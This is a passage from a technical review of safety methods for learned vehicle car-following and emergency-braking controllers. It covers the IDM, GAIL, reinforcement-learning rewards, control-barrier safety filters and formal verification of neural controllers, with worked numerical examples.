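| 0.5 | +1.71 |

The time-to-collision (TTC) term has almost no effect until a collision is near, and then it makes the follower accelerate. Below 10 m/s, where most of the driving took place, the relative-speed term has a coefficient of only 0.483 for an average driver, so it can add at most 0.48 m/s² of braking. At a TTC of 1 s, the two terms together accelerate the car by at least 0.26 m/s², not counting the law's other terms. The override takes control at 1.5 s, just as the TTC term starts to do harm, which would explain why such a mild rule worked so well.

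Abassi and colleagues interpret the term as a response to danger and link it to a 1976 theory that drivers time their braking by how fast the vehicle ahead appears to grow. The printed sign could be a misprint, but the crash rate suggests it is not. The weaker response to relative speed at low speeds may also have contributed to the crashes, since the two-term law lacks both features.

Human driving could plausibly produce a term like this. A driver one second from a collision has usually been braking for some time, and 0.8 s later may already be easing off. A formula fitted to that later acceleration would associate short times to collision with less braking. If so, the time shift did play a part, by affecting how the formula brakes in emergencies. Fitting the extended law to present acceleration and using it to control the vehicle would test this.

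The rational driving constraints would have exposed the problem. At a time to collision (TTC) of one second and a closing speed of 3 m/s, the TTC term adds about 0.45 m/s² of acceleration for each metre of gap lost, although a shorter gap should never increase acceleration. This example supports the constraints better than RACER does, because the reader can see which term breaks them. The constraints would still not have been enough to prevent all crashes, since the two-term law satisfies all three and crashed in 3.5% of runs.

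The extended law is readable, but it failed much as the plain LSTM did in the RACER study. A reader can find the suspect term with a pocket calculator, but only by checking the formula at short times to collision. A score averaged over millions of ordinary moments does not provide that check, and in this case it was better for the more dangerous law.

### Imitating whole drives

The formulas in *NOVA* were fitted one moment at a time. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a driving network in rollouts instead. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied it to highway driving. Two networks train against each other. The policy drives the car, and the discriminator tries to tell the policy's driving from recorded driving. Training repeats three steps:

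1. The policy drives in a simulator, and the program stores the states it meets and the actions it takes.
2. The discriminator $D$ trains to give values near 1 to the policy's driving and near 0 to recorded driving.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to receive lower values from the discriminator.

With $z$ for the state and $a$ for the action, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{policy}}\;\max_{D}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\bigl[\log D(z,a)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D(z,a)\bigr)\bigr]$$

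If a combination of state and action is twice as common in the policy's driving as in the recordings, the best discriminator assigns it a 2/3 probability of coming from the policy. When the policy's driving matches the recordings, the best discriminator assigns 1/2 to every combination.

This objective discourages crashes only because the recordings contain none. A perfect discriminator assigns a collision the value 1, which gives a loss of log 1 = 0, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for driving that matches the recordings. It assigns the same value to anything else that never occurs in the recordings, such as a harmless but unusual speed, so the basic method does not penalize a crash any more heavily.

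GAIL can nevertheless work well for a single car. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let it control one car in traffic replayed from NGSIM. That car collided about as often as one that used the IDM and a rule for changing lanes, and less often than cars controlled by networks trained on recorded actions alone. The IDM car may have collided because the replayed vehicles could not react to it.

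The problem got worse when the same policy controlled many cars, because one car's error also puts its neighbours into unfamiliar states. Training with up to 100 controlled cars at once slowed this decline. Adding penalties for collisions, leaving the road and braking harder than 3 m/s² made all three less common.

### An IDM with constants for each driver

Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, kept the IDM's formula and learned constants for each driver. *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the same highway results, and it explains that the method estimates only two values, the driver's desired speed and the amount of random variation in the driver's acceleration. The standard IDM does not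 include this random variation.

A particle filter estimates these values by keeping many guesses, called particles, and favouring those that predict the driver's motion best:

1. The program spreads the initial particles over a grid of possible desired speeds and amounts of variation.
2. For each particle it draws, it computes the IDM's acceleration, adds random variation and predicts the car's next position.
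3. It gives the particle a weight according to how probable the car's true next position is under that prediction.
4. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, and shifts some of them slightly so that the set does not collapse onto one guess too early.
5. It moves the car to its next recorded position and repeats the process.

At ten frames a second, a difference of 1 m/s² in acceleration changes the car's next position by only 5 mm, so the filter has to combine many steps to get enough information. Processing five seconds of driving by 20 vehicles took 30 seconds on an eight-core computer.

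Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared this hybrid with GAIL and four simpler models in 15 scenes from NGSIM and 15 from HighD. In each scene, the model under test controlled 20 vehicles for five seconds. The table gives the average number of collisions and the position error at the end of the five seconds.

| Model | Collisions, NGSIM | Position error, NGSIM (m) | Collisions, HighD | Position error, HighD (m) |
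|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0 | 5.90 | 0 | 8.02 |
| IDM, default constants | 0 | 27.78 | 0 | 18.30 |
| IDM, one fitted set of constants | 0 | 7.34 | 0 | 35.13 |
| GAIL | 53 | 10.42 | 15 | 13.63 |
| Constant speed | 113 | 6.24 | 0 | 2.42 |
| Constant acceleration of 1 m/s² | 119 | 12.64 | 27 | 11.01 |

There were only 20 cars, so the 53 collisions probably include the same overlap counted again at every time step it lasts. The counts therefore don't show what share of the cars crashed. They also can't be compared between the two datasets, because HighD has 25 frames a second and NGSIM has ten.

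In a congested NGSIM scene, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also counted hard decelerations and departures from the road. Cars driven by the three versions of the IDM never collided, braked hard or left the road, while GAIL's count of such events kept rising over the five seconds. The IDM cars therefore avoided collisions without emergency stops. That they stayed on the road is less informative, because the IDM only controls speed, whereas GAIL also steers.

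On HighD, GAIL collided in scenes where cars that held their speed did not. Like *NOVA*'s extended law, it did worse than a model that ignored the leader. The HighD scenes are also a poor test of the IDM, because a car could avoid a collision for five seconds without responding to the leader.

### What the IDM's formula costs in accuracy

In congestion, the hybrid had no collisions and the smallest position error, so the safe formula did not reduce accuracy there. However, the hybrid may have had an advantage over GAIL because, as the method is described, the filter estimated each driver's constants from the same recorded drive that the simulation then had to reproduce. GAIL had no such information about the individual driver.

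On HighD, the hybrid's error of 8.02 m was more than three times that of holding a constant speed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the constants they did not estimate, the minimum gap and the time gap, may be responsible, and the formula supports this. Their default IDM has a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², a time gap of 1 s and a standstill gap of 2 m. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), its desired gap is 24.2 m. Many German drivers follow at about 22 m, and even with an unlimited desired speed, the formula then gives

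$$3\left[1-\left(\frac{24.2}{22}\right)^2\right]\approx-0.6\ \text{m/s}^2$$

If the hybrid kept these defaults, it would brake behind a leader whom the real driver was content to follow, whatever desired speed it estimated. A steady acceleration error of 0.6 m/s² produces a position error of 7.5 m after five seconds. Estimating the time gap as well would fix this and keep the IDM's structure, but a short estimated gap would leave less room for error.

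A model can avoid collisions and still reproduce human driving poorly. The version with one fitted set of constants had no collisions, but its desired speed was 17.8 m/s (64 km/h), so it slowed down sharply on a German motorway. After five seconds it was 35 m from where the real car had been.

The formula also prevents collisions only with the vehicle being followed. In a separate test on merging traffic, the ordinary IDM collided because it did not account for cars joining from another lane. A cooperative version that always yielded had no collisions, but its speeds fell towards zero. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a particle filter to estimate the cooperative version's constants, including how readily each driver yields. The resulting model also had no collisions, and it followed the recorded drives more closely than the others.

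### Adding a rule to the imitator

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) keeps GAIL and restricts its actions, instead of replacing the imitating network with the IDM. It defines an action as safe if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards by emergency braking or swerving, whatever the other vehicles do within assumed limits. The program divides the possible accelerations into small boxes and checks which are safe. If the network outputs an unsafe action, a final safety layer moves it to the nearest safe box. The layer works as an override, but the network can also train with it in place.

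They tested the method on one straight section of HighD, replacing a single car in the recorded traffic. The table shows the results for the simpler of their two policy types.

| Version of GAIL | Average position error over 4 s (m) | Runs with a crash or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.47 | 13% |
| Penalty for collisions | 0.48 | 22% |
| Safety layer added after training | 0.60 | 0% |
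| Safety layer during and after training | 0.59 | 0% |

The penalty made the policy less safe here, whereas the 2020 GAIL study had found that penalties helped. Geiger and Straehle suggest that their small dataset, about 1,500 recorded drives, may be the reason. With their more flexible type of policy, the rate was 11% with or without the penalty. The safety layer brought the rate to zero for both types but increased average position error by 12 to 15 cm. Geiger and Straehle had removed starting states that were already unsafe, and they did not count vehicles behind the controlled car against it.

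In theory, a network should imitate better if it trains with the safety layer, because it learns to drive from the states that the layer's corrections lead to. Geiger and Straehle prove that the imitation error of a network trained this way grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive, while adding the layer after training can make the error grow with the square of the length. Over four seconds of real traffic, the difference in error was about a centimetre.

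## Reinforcement learning with a safety reward and with an override

An agent trained by trial and error can learn from its own crashes, unlike a model trained by imitation, because it can crash thousands of times in a simulator without doing harm. Developers mainly make such an agent safe by including terms for time to collision, following distance and smoothness in its reward, or by adding an override. The reinforcement learner in *FollowNet* had a crash penalty in its reward and never collided, but a penalty does not guarantee that an agent will avoid crashes.

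### How a crash penalty can be too small

A reinforcement learner maximises its average reward, so it will accept some risk of a crash if doing so brings enough reward. Suppose an agent can follow its leader closely or at a distance during drives of 50 seconds, or 500 steps. Following closely earns 0.02 points more per step, or 10 points per drive, because short gaps score as efficient. It also causes a crash in one drive in 1,000. If the penalty for a crash is 3,000 points, the agent loses an average of 3 points per drive to crashes and is still 7 points better off following closely. The penalty would have to exceed 10,000 points for following at a distance to score higher.

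In general, the penalty must exceed the gain per drive divided by the probability of a crash, so rarer crashes require larger penalties. The agent also has to experience the crash to learn from it. If it trains on 1,000 such drives, there is a 37% chance that it never crashes, in which case the size of the penalty makes no difference.

### A reward for time to collision, headway and smoothness

The best-known early attempt to combine a safety reward with an override is the 2020 journal version of *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*. Zhu and colleagues used the same algorithm (DDPG) and the same small network as in their 2018 imitation study, again with acceleration limited to ±3 m/s². They took 1,341 car-following events from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80, trained on 938 of them and tested on the other 403. The reward at each step is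 the sum of three terms with equal weights:

$$F_{\text{TTC}}=\begin{cases}\log(\mathrm{TTC}/4)&\text{if }0\le\mathrm{TTC}\le4\text{ s}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad F_{\text{headway}}=\frac{1}{0.4365\,h\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\frac{(\ln h-0.4226)^2}{2\times0.4365^2}}\qquad F_{\text{jerk}}=-\frac{\text{jerk}^2}{3600}$$

Here $h$ is the time headway, the time between the two cars passing the same point. The headway term is a curve fitted to the headways of the recorded drivers, and it peaks at about 0.65 points at 1.26 s. Zhu and colleagues mention that Germany recommends 1.8 s and that, according to several American driver training programs, it is difficult to follow safely at less than 2 s. Yet their headway term adds 0.57 points at 1 s and only 0.38 at 2 s. The trained agent kept an average headway of 1.24 s, compared with 1.61 s for the human drivers.

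The TTC term falls towards minus infinity as a collision approaches, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a severe punishment. The total penalty is milder, because the car spends little time at the lowest values. A follower that closes on its leader at constant speed goes from a TTC of 4 s to a collision in 40 steps and loses about 37 points (with natural logarithms), which ideal following would recover in less than six seconds.

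The discount factor, again 0.9 per step, reduces the penalty further. When the TTC is still 4 s, the 37 points are discounted to 2.9. A single 37-point penalty at impact would be discounted to about 0.5, so spreading the penalty over the approach does help.

### What the safety check added

Zhu and colleagues expected that the agent might still take unsafe actions after training, so they added an override. It compares the spacing with a stopping distance:

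$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\times1\text{ s}+\frac{v^2}{2\times3}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\times3}$$

This is a simple form of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance rule, with a response time of one second, no acceleration during the response, and braking at 3 m/s² for both cars. A follower travelling at 15 m/s must keep a spacing of at least 15 m if the leader is travelling at the same speed, or 28.5 m if the leader is travelling at 12 m/s. Whenever the spacing is shorter than required, the follower brakes at 3 m/s², whatever acceleration the network outputs.

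Without the check, the agent collided 447 times in 3,000 training events, or 15%. With it, there were no collisions in training or testing. Training was also faster with the check, and the reward started to level off after about 250 events.

The 15% includes the agent's early attempts and the effect of random noise added to its actions, so it is not the crash rate of a trained agent. Zhu and colleagues do not report how the trained network performed in the test events without the check, or how often the check overrode it. It is therefore unclear how much of the zero crash rate is due to the network.

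The 2019 preprint by Zhu and colleagues provides limited evidence of how the agent behaves without the check, which they had not yet added. The TTC fell below 5 s in about 8% of the agent's events, compared with 35% for the human drivers, but the preprint gives no collision count. The agent earned an average reward of about 0.64 per step, the same as the later agent with the check, so a high average reward is weak evidence that an agent avoids crashes.

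The two versions also differ in other ways, so the check cannot explain every difference between them. The preprint penalised any TTC below 7 s and used a discount factor of 0.99, so an event four seconds away kept 67% of its value. The later agent's factor of 0.9 gave far less weight to future events, but that matters less when a separate check does the emergency braking.

The check also depends on its assumptions about braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 19 m apart, which is close to the agent's preferred distance. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 14 m. A follower that brakes immediately at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 m to stop but has only 33 m, so it hits the leader at about 5 m/s. The result of zero collisions on Interstate 80 comes from dense traffic, where drivers seldom brake that hard.

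Zhu and colleagues also compared their agent with a hand-written controller that uses model predictive control, which replans the next second of driving at every step within fixed limits. They describe their agent's driving as only slightly better. Its clearest advantage was computing time, at 0.05 s for a drive that took the controller 13 s.

### Training behind a leader that brakes at random

In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) criticised earlier agents for being unable to brake fully. Their agent can brake at up to 9 m/s² and has no override. It combines two networks, one for an open road and one for following another vehicle, and applies the lower of the two accelerations.

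The following network never trains behind a recorded leader. A random process generates the leader's speed instead:

$$v_{\text{lead}}(t+\Delta t)=v_{\text{lead}}(t)+0.132\,\bigl(7.5-v_{\text{lead}}(t)\bigr)\Delta t+3.847\,\Delta W$$

The middle term pulls the speed back towards an average of 7.5 m/s, and $\Delta W$ is a random number with variance $\Delta t$. The program then limits the speed to between 0 and 16.6 m/s. Before that limit applies, the speed typically changes by about 3.6 m/s within a second. The agent therefore constantly encounters hard braking, which is rare in recordings of human drivers.

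The reward is $R_{\text{safe}}+0.5\,R_{\text{gap}}+0.004\,R_{\text{jerk}}$. The gap term pays most at a spacing of 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel. The other two are

$$R_{\text{safe}}=-\tanh\!\left(\frac{b-2}{9}\right)\ \text{ if } b>2,\qquad b=\frac{r^2}{s},\qquad R_{\text{jerk}}=-\left(\frac{\text{jerk}}{2}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the relative speed, $s$ is the spacing, and $b$ applies only when the gap is closing. Hart and colleagues describe $b$ as the least braking that would avoid a collision. As printed, it is twice that figure, which makes the agent more cautious. When the follower is closing at 10 m/s from 20 m away, for example, braking at 2.5 m/s² would be enough, but the formula gives 5 m/s² and a penalty of 0.32 points.

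There is no separate penalty for a crash, and the safety term subtracts at most 1 point per step. The comfort term can subtract much more. Going from no braking to 9 m/s² in a single step of 0.1 s subtracts 8.1 points, while building up to it over a second subtracts 0.8 in total. In principle, this trade-off could make an agent brake too late. The agent can avoid the trade-off by starting to brake early, and a discount factor of 0.95 gives it more incentive to do so than Zhu and colleagues' 0.9.

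When a simulated leader braked at 9 m/s² to a standstill, the agent stopped without a collision, braking at up to about 5 m/s². It also avoided collisions behind random leaders and behind 15 leaders recorded in Naples, where its lowest time to collision was 1.99 s, compared with 2.04 s for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). A line of five such agents damped the leader's speed changes.

In another test, Hart and colleagues fitted the IDM to one Naples driver and used the fitted constants in the agent's reward. The agent then reproduced that driver's gaps 7% better than the IDM did, on the measure used for the fit, although the agent had never trained on the driver's motion.

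This result supports the view that a good reward and varied training can replace an override. However, the sample is small. If the true crash rate were 10%, there would still be a 21% chance of seeing no crash in 15 drives. All of the training was also at city speeds, so the result provides little evidence about motorway driving.

### Overrides that act before the limit

The check on Interstate 80 does nothing until the spacing is too short, and then it brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function restricts the model earlier and more gently. It assigns each state a safety margin, which is positive when the state is safe, and limits how fast the margin may shrink. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, test one with the margin and condition

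$$m=s-3-1.5\,v,\qquad m_{\text{next}}\ge0.8\,m_{\text{now}}$$

The margin may shrink by at most a fifth in each 0.1 s step. The override, called a filter in these papers, applies whichever acceleration meets this condition and is closest to the model's output.

Suppose a follower at 20 m/s is closing on a leader at 15 m/s. At a spacing of 36 m, the margin is 3 m and must be at least 2.4 m after the next step. The closing speed reduces it to 2.5 m, which is 0.1 m more than required, so the follower may accelerate at up to 0.67 m/s². It must brake at 0.67 m/s² or more at a spacing of 35 m, and at 2 m/s² or more at 34 m.

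Zhou and colleagues applied such filters to 12 controllers without retraining them. Eight came from reinforcement learning on stored data, three came from imitation, and one was the IDM. The leader either braked once or drove in stop-and-go traffic. The simulated car was tested under four conditions: normal weight on a level road, extra weight, an uphill slope, and extra weight on an uphill slope with a weaker response to the controls. In the table, a drive counts as safe if the car never collides and the margin never falls below zero.

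| Override | Collisions in 2,400 drives | Safe drives | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 904 | 41.7% | – |
| Barrier filter assuming one type of car | 0 | 74.4% | 8.1% |
| Barrier filter allowing for eight types of car | 0 | 99.0% | 8.0% |

Both filters prevented every collision while leaving about 92% of actions unchanged. They enforce the same rule, so the difference in safe drives comes from the car properties and road conditions used in their calculations. The simpler filter uses a single weight, slope and response to the controls, but a heavier car brakes less than it calculates. The stricter filter requires an action to be safe for all eight combinations of weight, slope and response. Zhou and colleagues' new method, which adjusts its safety margin based on observed prediction errors, fell between the two filters, with 94.3% of drives safe.

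The stricter filter made the driving rougher, raising the 95th-percentile jerk from 0.9 to 3.0 m/s³, although the unfiltered figure excludes the driving that would have followed the crashes. The test conditions favoured the filters, because the simulator gave them exact speeds and distances and the lead vehicle never braked harder than 4 m/s².

The leader's behavior remains the hardest thing to predict. In one of Zhou and colleagues' analyses, 97% of the unusually large prediction errors occurred while the leader was changing speed. To address this, Lee, Han and Chung (2026) collect a sample of leader accelerations and design a filter that guards against all but the most extreme (*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*). The filter met its safety target in 99.97% of 10,000 simulated trials, above the guaranteed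 minimum of 85%. It also allowed 5.9 m/s² more acceleration on average than a filter that assumes the worst case.

The promise depends on the assumption that the leader's acceleration at each step is independent of its acceleration at the step before. A real driver who is braking hard will almost certainly still be braking a tenth of a second later, which makes long runs of bad steps much more common than calculated.

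Filters can also intervene unnecessarily. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, a 2026 paper on learned control of several vehicles at once, the controller without the filter crashed in 4 of 100 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter prevented all of these crashes but also intervened in cases that would have ended safely.

Training with the filter switched on can reduce the need for it. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) continued training unsafe agents in three ways. Agents with a TTC reward and no filter collided an average of 2.29 times per kilometre during this training, and those with a reward based on the barrier function collided 0.96 times. The third group trained with a filter and lost reward whenever it intervened. These agents avoided the crashes during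 training, and afterwards they collided as rarely without the filter as the second group. When they drove with the filter, it changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7% before the extra training.

### Why braking for the car ahead can cause a crash behind

All of these car-following overrides respond only to the leader, and they brake in an emergency. Suppose a car has a leader 15 m ahead and a truck 15 m behind, all at 20 m/s. The leader brakes at 7.5 m/s² and stops after 27 m. If the car does the same, it stays 15 m behind the leader. The truck driver takes half a second to react and can brake at only 5 m/s², so the truck needs 50 m to stop but has only 42 m. It hits the car at about 9 m/s.

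If the car brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead, it stops after 36 m. That leaves about 5 m in front and just over 1 m behind. The car avoids both crashes by using some of the space ahead to give the truck more room.

Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, trained an agent to find such compromises. It receives the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind, and the speeds and accelerations of all three vehicles. A collision carries a penalty of 3,000 points, and at every step without a collision the reward falls as either gap gets shorter. In one test, a truck cut in behind the agent just as the vehicle ahead began to brake. The agent first accelerated, then braked, and hit neither vehicle. A check based only on the vehicle ahead might well have blocked the acceleration.

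Chen and colleagues then varied the braking of the vehicles in front and behind from 0 to 7.5 m/s² and ran each of 400 combinations 100 times. They counted any gap under 2 m as a collision. The agent succeeded in 99% of cases, though this figure apparently includes only cases where it had room to stop. A rule that brakes at 7.5 m/s² once the time to collision with the vehicle in front falls below 1.4 s succeeded in 36.77% of cases.

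The comparison favors the agent because the rule reacts late and has no information about the vehicle behind. A hand-written rule that balanced the gaps ahead and behind would be a fairer baseline.

### A learned braking policy with a calculated bound

In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) tested a stronger hand-written method on the same problem. Three vehicles weighing 4.5 to 5.9 tonnes drive at about 20 m/s, 5 to 10 m apart, and warn each other by radio. The first brakes at 6 m/s², and the third does the same after 0.8 s. The second can respond after 0.5 s and is the only one whose braking can vary.

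The hand-written method calculates the total harm for every constant braking rate and picks the rate with the least. Harm is based on the square of the speed difference at impact, weighted by the vehicles' masses. The learned policy can vary its braking from moment to moment. The hybrid predicts how much harm each method would cause and uses the one with less. To test this safeguard, Wang and colleagues used a policy that had not finished training.

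| Method | Drives with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated constant braking alone | 85.3% | 9.85 |
| Learned policy alone | 74.7% | 12.23 |
| Hybrid | 59.9% | 7.36 |

The unfinished policy crashed less often than the hand-written method, so it would look safer if only collisions were counted. But it did more harm, which means its crashes were more violent on average.

The hybrid's lower harm follows almost directly from its method. If its predictions are right, choosing the less harmful option in each case cannot cause more harm on average than always using the same option. In this simulation the predictions were very good because the hybrid knew each vehicle's speed, braking limit and delay. On a real road, a wrong estimate of the last vehicle's brakes could make it choose the more harmful option.

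Wang and colleagues also tested hybrids with fully trained policies in 10,000 random cases. The hybrids collided in 59% and 60% of cases, with an average harm of about 5.7. When the second vehicle braked as hard as it could, the collision rate was 94% and the harm was 33.6.

The second vehicle could not have prevented most of the collisions in this 59%. If the third vehicle's stopping distance exceeds the first's by more than the two gaps combined, no action by the second vehicle can prevent a crash. With the speeds, gaps and delays in this test, that is true in roughly 56% of cases. The trained hybrids therefore avoided nearly all the crashes that the second vehicle could have prevented, while the best constant braking rate avoided only about a third of them. Preventing the other crashes would take longer gaps, shorter delays or better brakes on the last vehicle.

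## A learned highway controller checked by formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every situation that its assumptions allow, including those that nobody thought to simulate. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a condition under which a car on a single lane never hits another, then checked two neural controllers against it. Both failed the check, although each had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash.

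The task comes from a case study that Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk wrote for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. It uses highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator for training reinforcement learning agents. In the single-lane version, the controller can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. A neural network scores each action from the positions and speeds of the controlled car and up to four others, and the software carries out the action with the highest score.

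### What the proof covers

Platzer (2025) describes differential dynamic logic as a logic for specifying and verifying hybrid systems, in which step-by-step decisions interact with continuous motion. A car under computer control is one example. The theorem for a car behind a leader has the form

$$\text{safe start}\;\rightarrow\;[(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*]\ \ \text{no collision}$$

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program", and the star means that control and motion alternate any number of times. The leader may choose any acceleration within its limits, at any moment. The follower must choose at least once every $T$ seconds, but the intervals can vary. When the follower brakes, it decelerates at $b_{\text{own}}$ or more. The leader can brake at up to $b_{\text{lead}}$, which is at least as large as $b_{\text{own}}$. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed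 limit.

The proof works by induction and uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out a collision and stays true through every round of control and motion. Here the invariant is roughly that the follower could still stop behind the leader if it braked at $b_{\text{own}}$ from now on and the leader braked at $b_{\text{lead}}$. No permitted round can break this condition, so the guarantee holds for a trip of any length. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that many other tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings cover only a limited time.

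KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems in this logic, checked the proofs. The eight proofs that Prebet and colleagues list took about three minutes of computing time in total, not counting the human work of writing the model and guiding the proofs.

### Which accelerations are safe

The proof yields a test for any acceleration $a$ that the controller proposes. In terms of the spacing $s$, and provided the follower is still moving after $T$ seconds, the test is

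$$s>\frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}+\left(1+\frac{a}{b_{\text{own}}}\right)\left(vT+\tfrac12aT^2\right)$$

The first two terms give the difference between the cars' stopping distances. The product after them is the extra room the follower needs because it may keep accelerating at $a$ for $T$ seconds before it can start to brake. If the follower brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ immediately, the first bracket is zero, so the product is too. Braking harder than $b_{\text{own}}$ requires the same spacing, because the follower may not be able to sustain it. A separate case covers gentle braking that stops the car within $T$ seconds.

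This expands to the distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but with the proposed acceleration in place of the car's maximum acceleration. A car holding its speed therefore needs less room than the original formula requires.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the follower chooses an action once a second, its guaranteed braking is 4 m/s², and the leader can brake at 5 m/s². The follower's stopping distance is 50 m and the leader's is 40 m.

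| Action | Calculation | Spacing must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 50 − 40 | 10 m |
| Hold speed | 50 − 40 + 1 × 20 | 30 m |
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 50 − 40 + 2 × 22 | 54 m |

At a spacing of 40 m, the follower may brake or hold its speed, but it may not accelerate. If it holds its speed for a second while the leader brakes as hard as possible, it covers 20 m and then needs another 50 m to stop. It has 80 m available, the spacing plus the leader's stopping distance, so it stops with 10 m to spare. If it accelerates instead, it covers 22 m in the first second, reaches 24 m/s and needs another 72 m to stop. That is 14 m more than it has, so it hits the leader at about 10.6 m/s.

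### 14,917 regions of unsafe decisions

To check a network in advance, a program has to search for any state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's chosen action fails the safety test. Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed for this purpose in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). NCubeV relies on the fact that each of the network's units outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs. The possible inputs therefore divide into flat-sided regions, and the whole network is linear within each one. Unlike most programs for verifying networks, NCubeV can handle the squares of speeds in the safety test. It either proves that no violation exists or lists all the regions that contain one.

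The first network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Prebet and colleagues reported in their conference talk that it had no crashes in 1,000 runs in ordinary simulated traffic, where other cars follow the IDM. NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to examine the two-car case and returned 14,917 regions in which the network made an unsafe decision.

An unsafe decision does not always cause a crash. Accelerating at a spacing of 40 m in the example above does no harm unless the leader brakes hard, and even then the follower may avoid a crash if the leader does not brake fully. To find actual crashes, Prebet and colleagues started simulated drives from representative states in the regions. They found 538 crashes behind an IDM leader, all of which braking would have avoided, and 3,593 behind a leader that made an emergency stop.

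The number of regions doesn't measure how often the network would make a mistake on the road. The regions differ in size, and the program divides them according to the network's internal structure, so a larger network can produce more regions for the same faulty behavior. The 538 crashes are easier to interpret. They happened behind the same kind of leader as in the 1,000 runs without a crash, but from starting states that those runs didn't include.

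### Why the network braked too late

The network failed worst when the leader's behavior and the follower's brakes were both changed. The leader made an emergency stop, the follower could brake only at the specified minimum, $b_{\text{own}}$, and the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. All the runs started in states that satisfied the invariant, so timely braking would have prevented every crash.

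One of the three training gaps that Prebet and colleagues identify is that leaders hardly ever braked hard. The IDM brakes sharply when it has to, but it seldom has to in the simulator's flowing traffic, so a controller trained behind IDM leaders gets little practice responding to hard braking.

The second gap is in braking power. The specification allows the "brake" action to produce any deceleration between the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, but the simulator always gave the agent the maximum. Suppose the two cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, now 25 m apart, and the follower holds its speed for a second before braking. If it brakes at 5 m/s², like the leader, it stops with 5 m to spare. At 4 m/s², it needs 10 m more and hits the leader at about 6 m/s. Training only with braking at 5 m/s² would not teach the agent to avoid this crash.

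The third gap is in the starting states, which Prebet and colleagues think the simulator draws from a small part of the range the specification allows. They think so because NCubeV found many starting states that led to crashes in ordinary IDM traffic.

It is unclear how much each gap contributed to the 996 crashes. The test with the hard-braking leader also reduced the follower's braking power, and Prebet and colleagues did not report separate results for the two changes.

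Prebet and colleagues had removed a worse mismatch before training this network. The agents supplied with the case study controlled acceleration only indirectly. Their actions raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple controller then moved the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the action labelled "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s, and the car sped up. A safety proof that relies on braking does not apply when the "brake" action can make the car accelerate. The team therefore changed the simulator's settings and trained new networks whose actions matched the written specification.

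### A better-trained network that still failed

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues tried to close the gaps. They started 80% of training runs in states that satisfied the invariant. In every control round, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, which it then continued, so 80% of them would be braking within ten rounds. They also simplified the task by setting the minimum and maximum braking to the same value, 5 m/s², so the network no longer had to allow for weak brakes.

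The new network had only two layers of 16 units, because the computation needed for an exhaustive check grows exponentially with the network's size. Prebet and colleagues trained it for up to 40,000 steps, twice as long as in the supplied set-up, and kept the best version, from step 22,000. That version had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind lead vehicles that braked hard.

The exhaustive check took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions with unsafe decisions. Drives from representative states produced 4,852 crashes behind IDM leaders and 8,713 behind braking leaders. These totals are higher than the first network's, but they aren't directly comparable because the second check covered traffic with two to five cars instead of just two, and the braking limits differed.

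This result bears on whether wider training can replace rules. Hart and colleagues trained their agent behind leaders that braked hard at random, and it passed all its simulated tests. The second network here had similar training and also passed, in far more runs. But 1,000 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to the starts and leaders that the simulator generates. The runs provide very little evidence about the other permitted states. The result doesn't show that training can't work, because the starting states still came from the simulator's generator, which may have kept missing the same parts of the range, and a network with 32 hidden units may have been too small.

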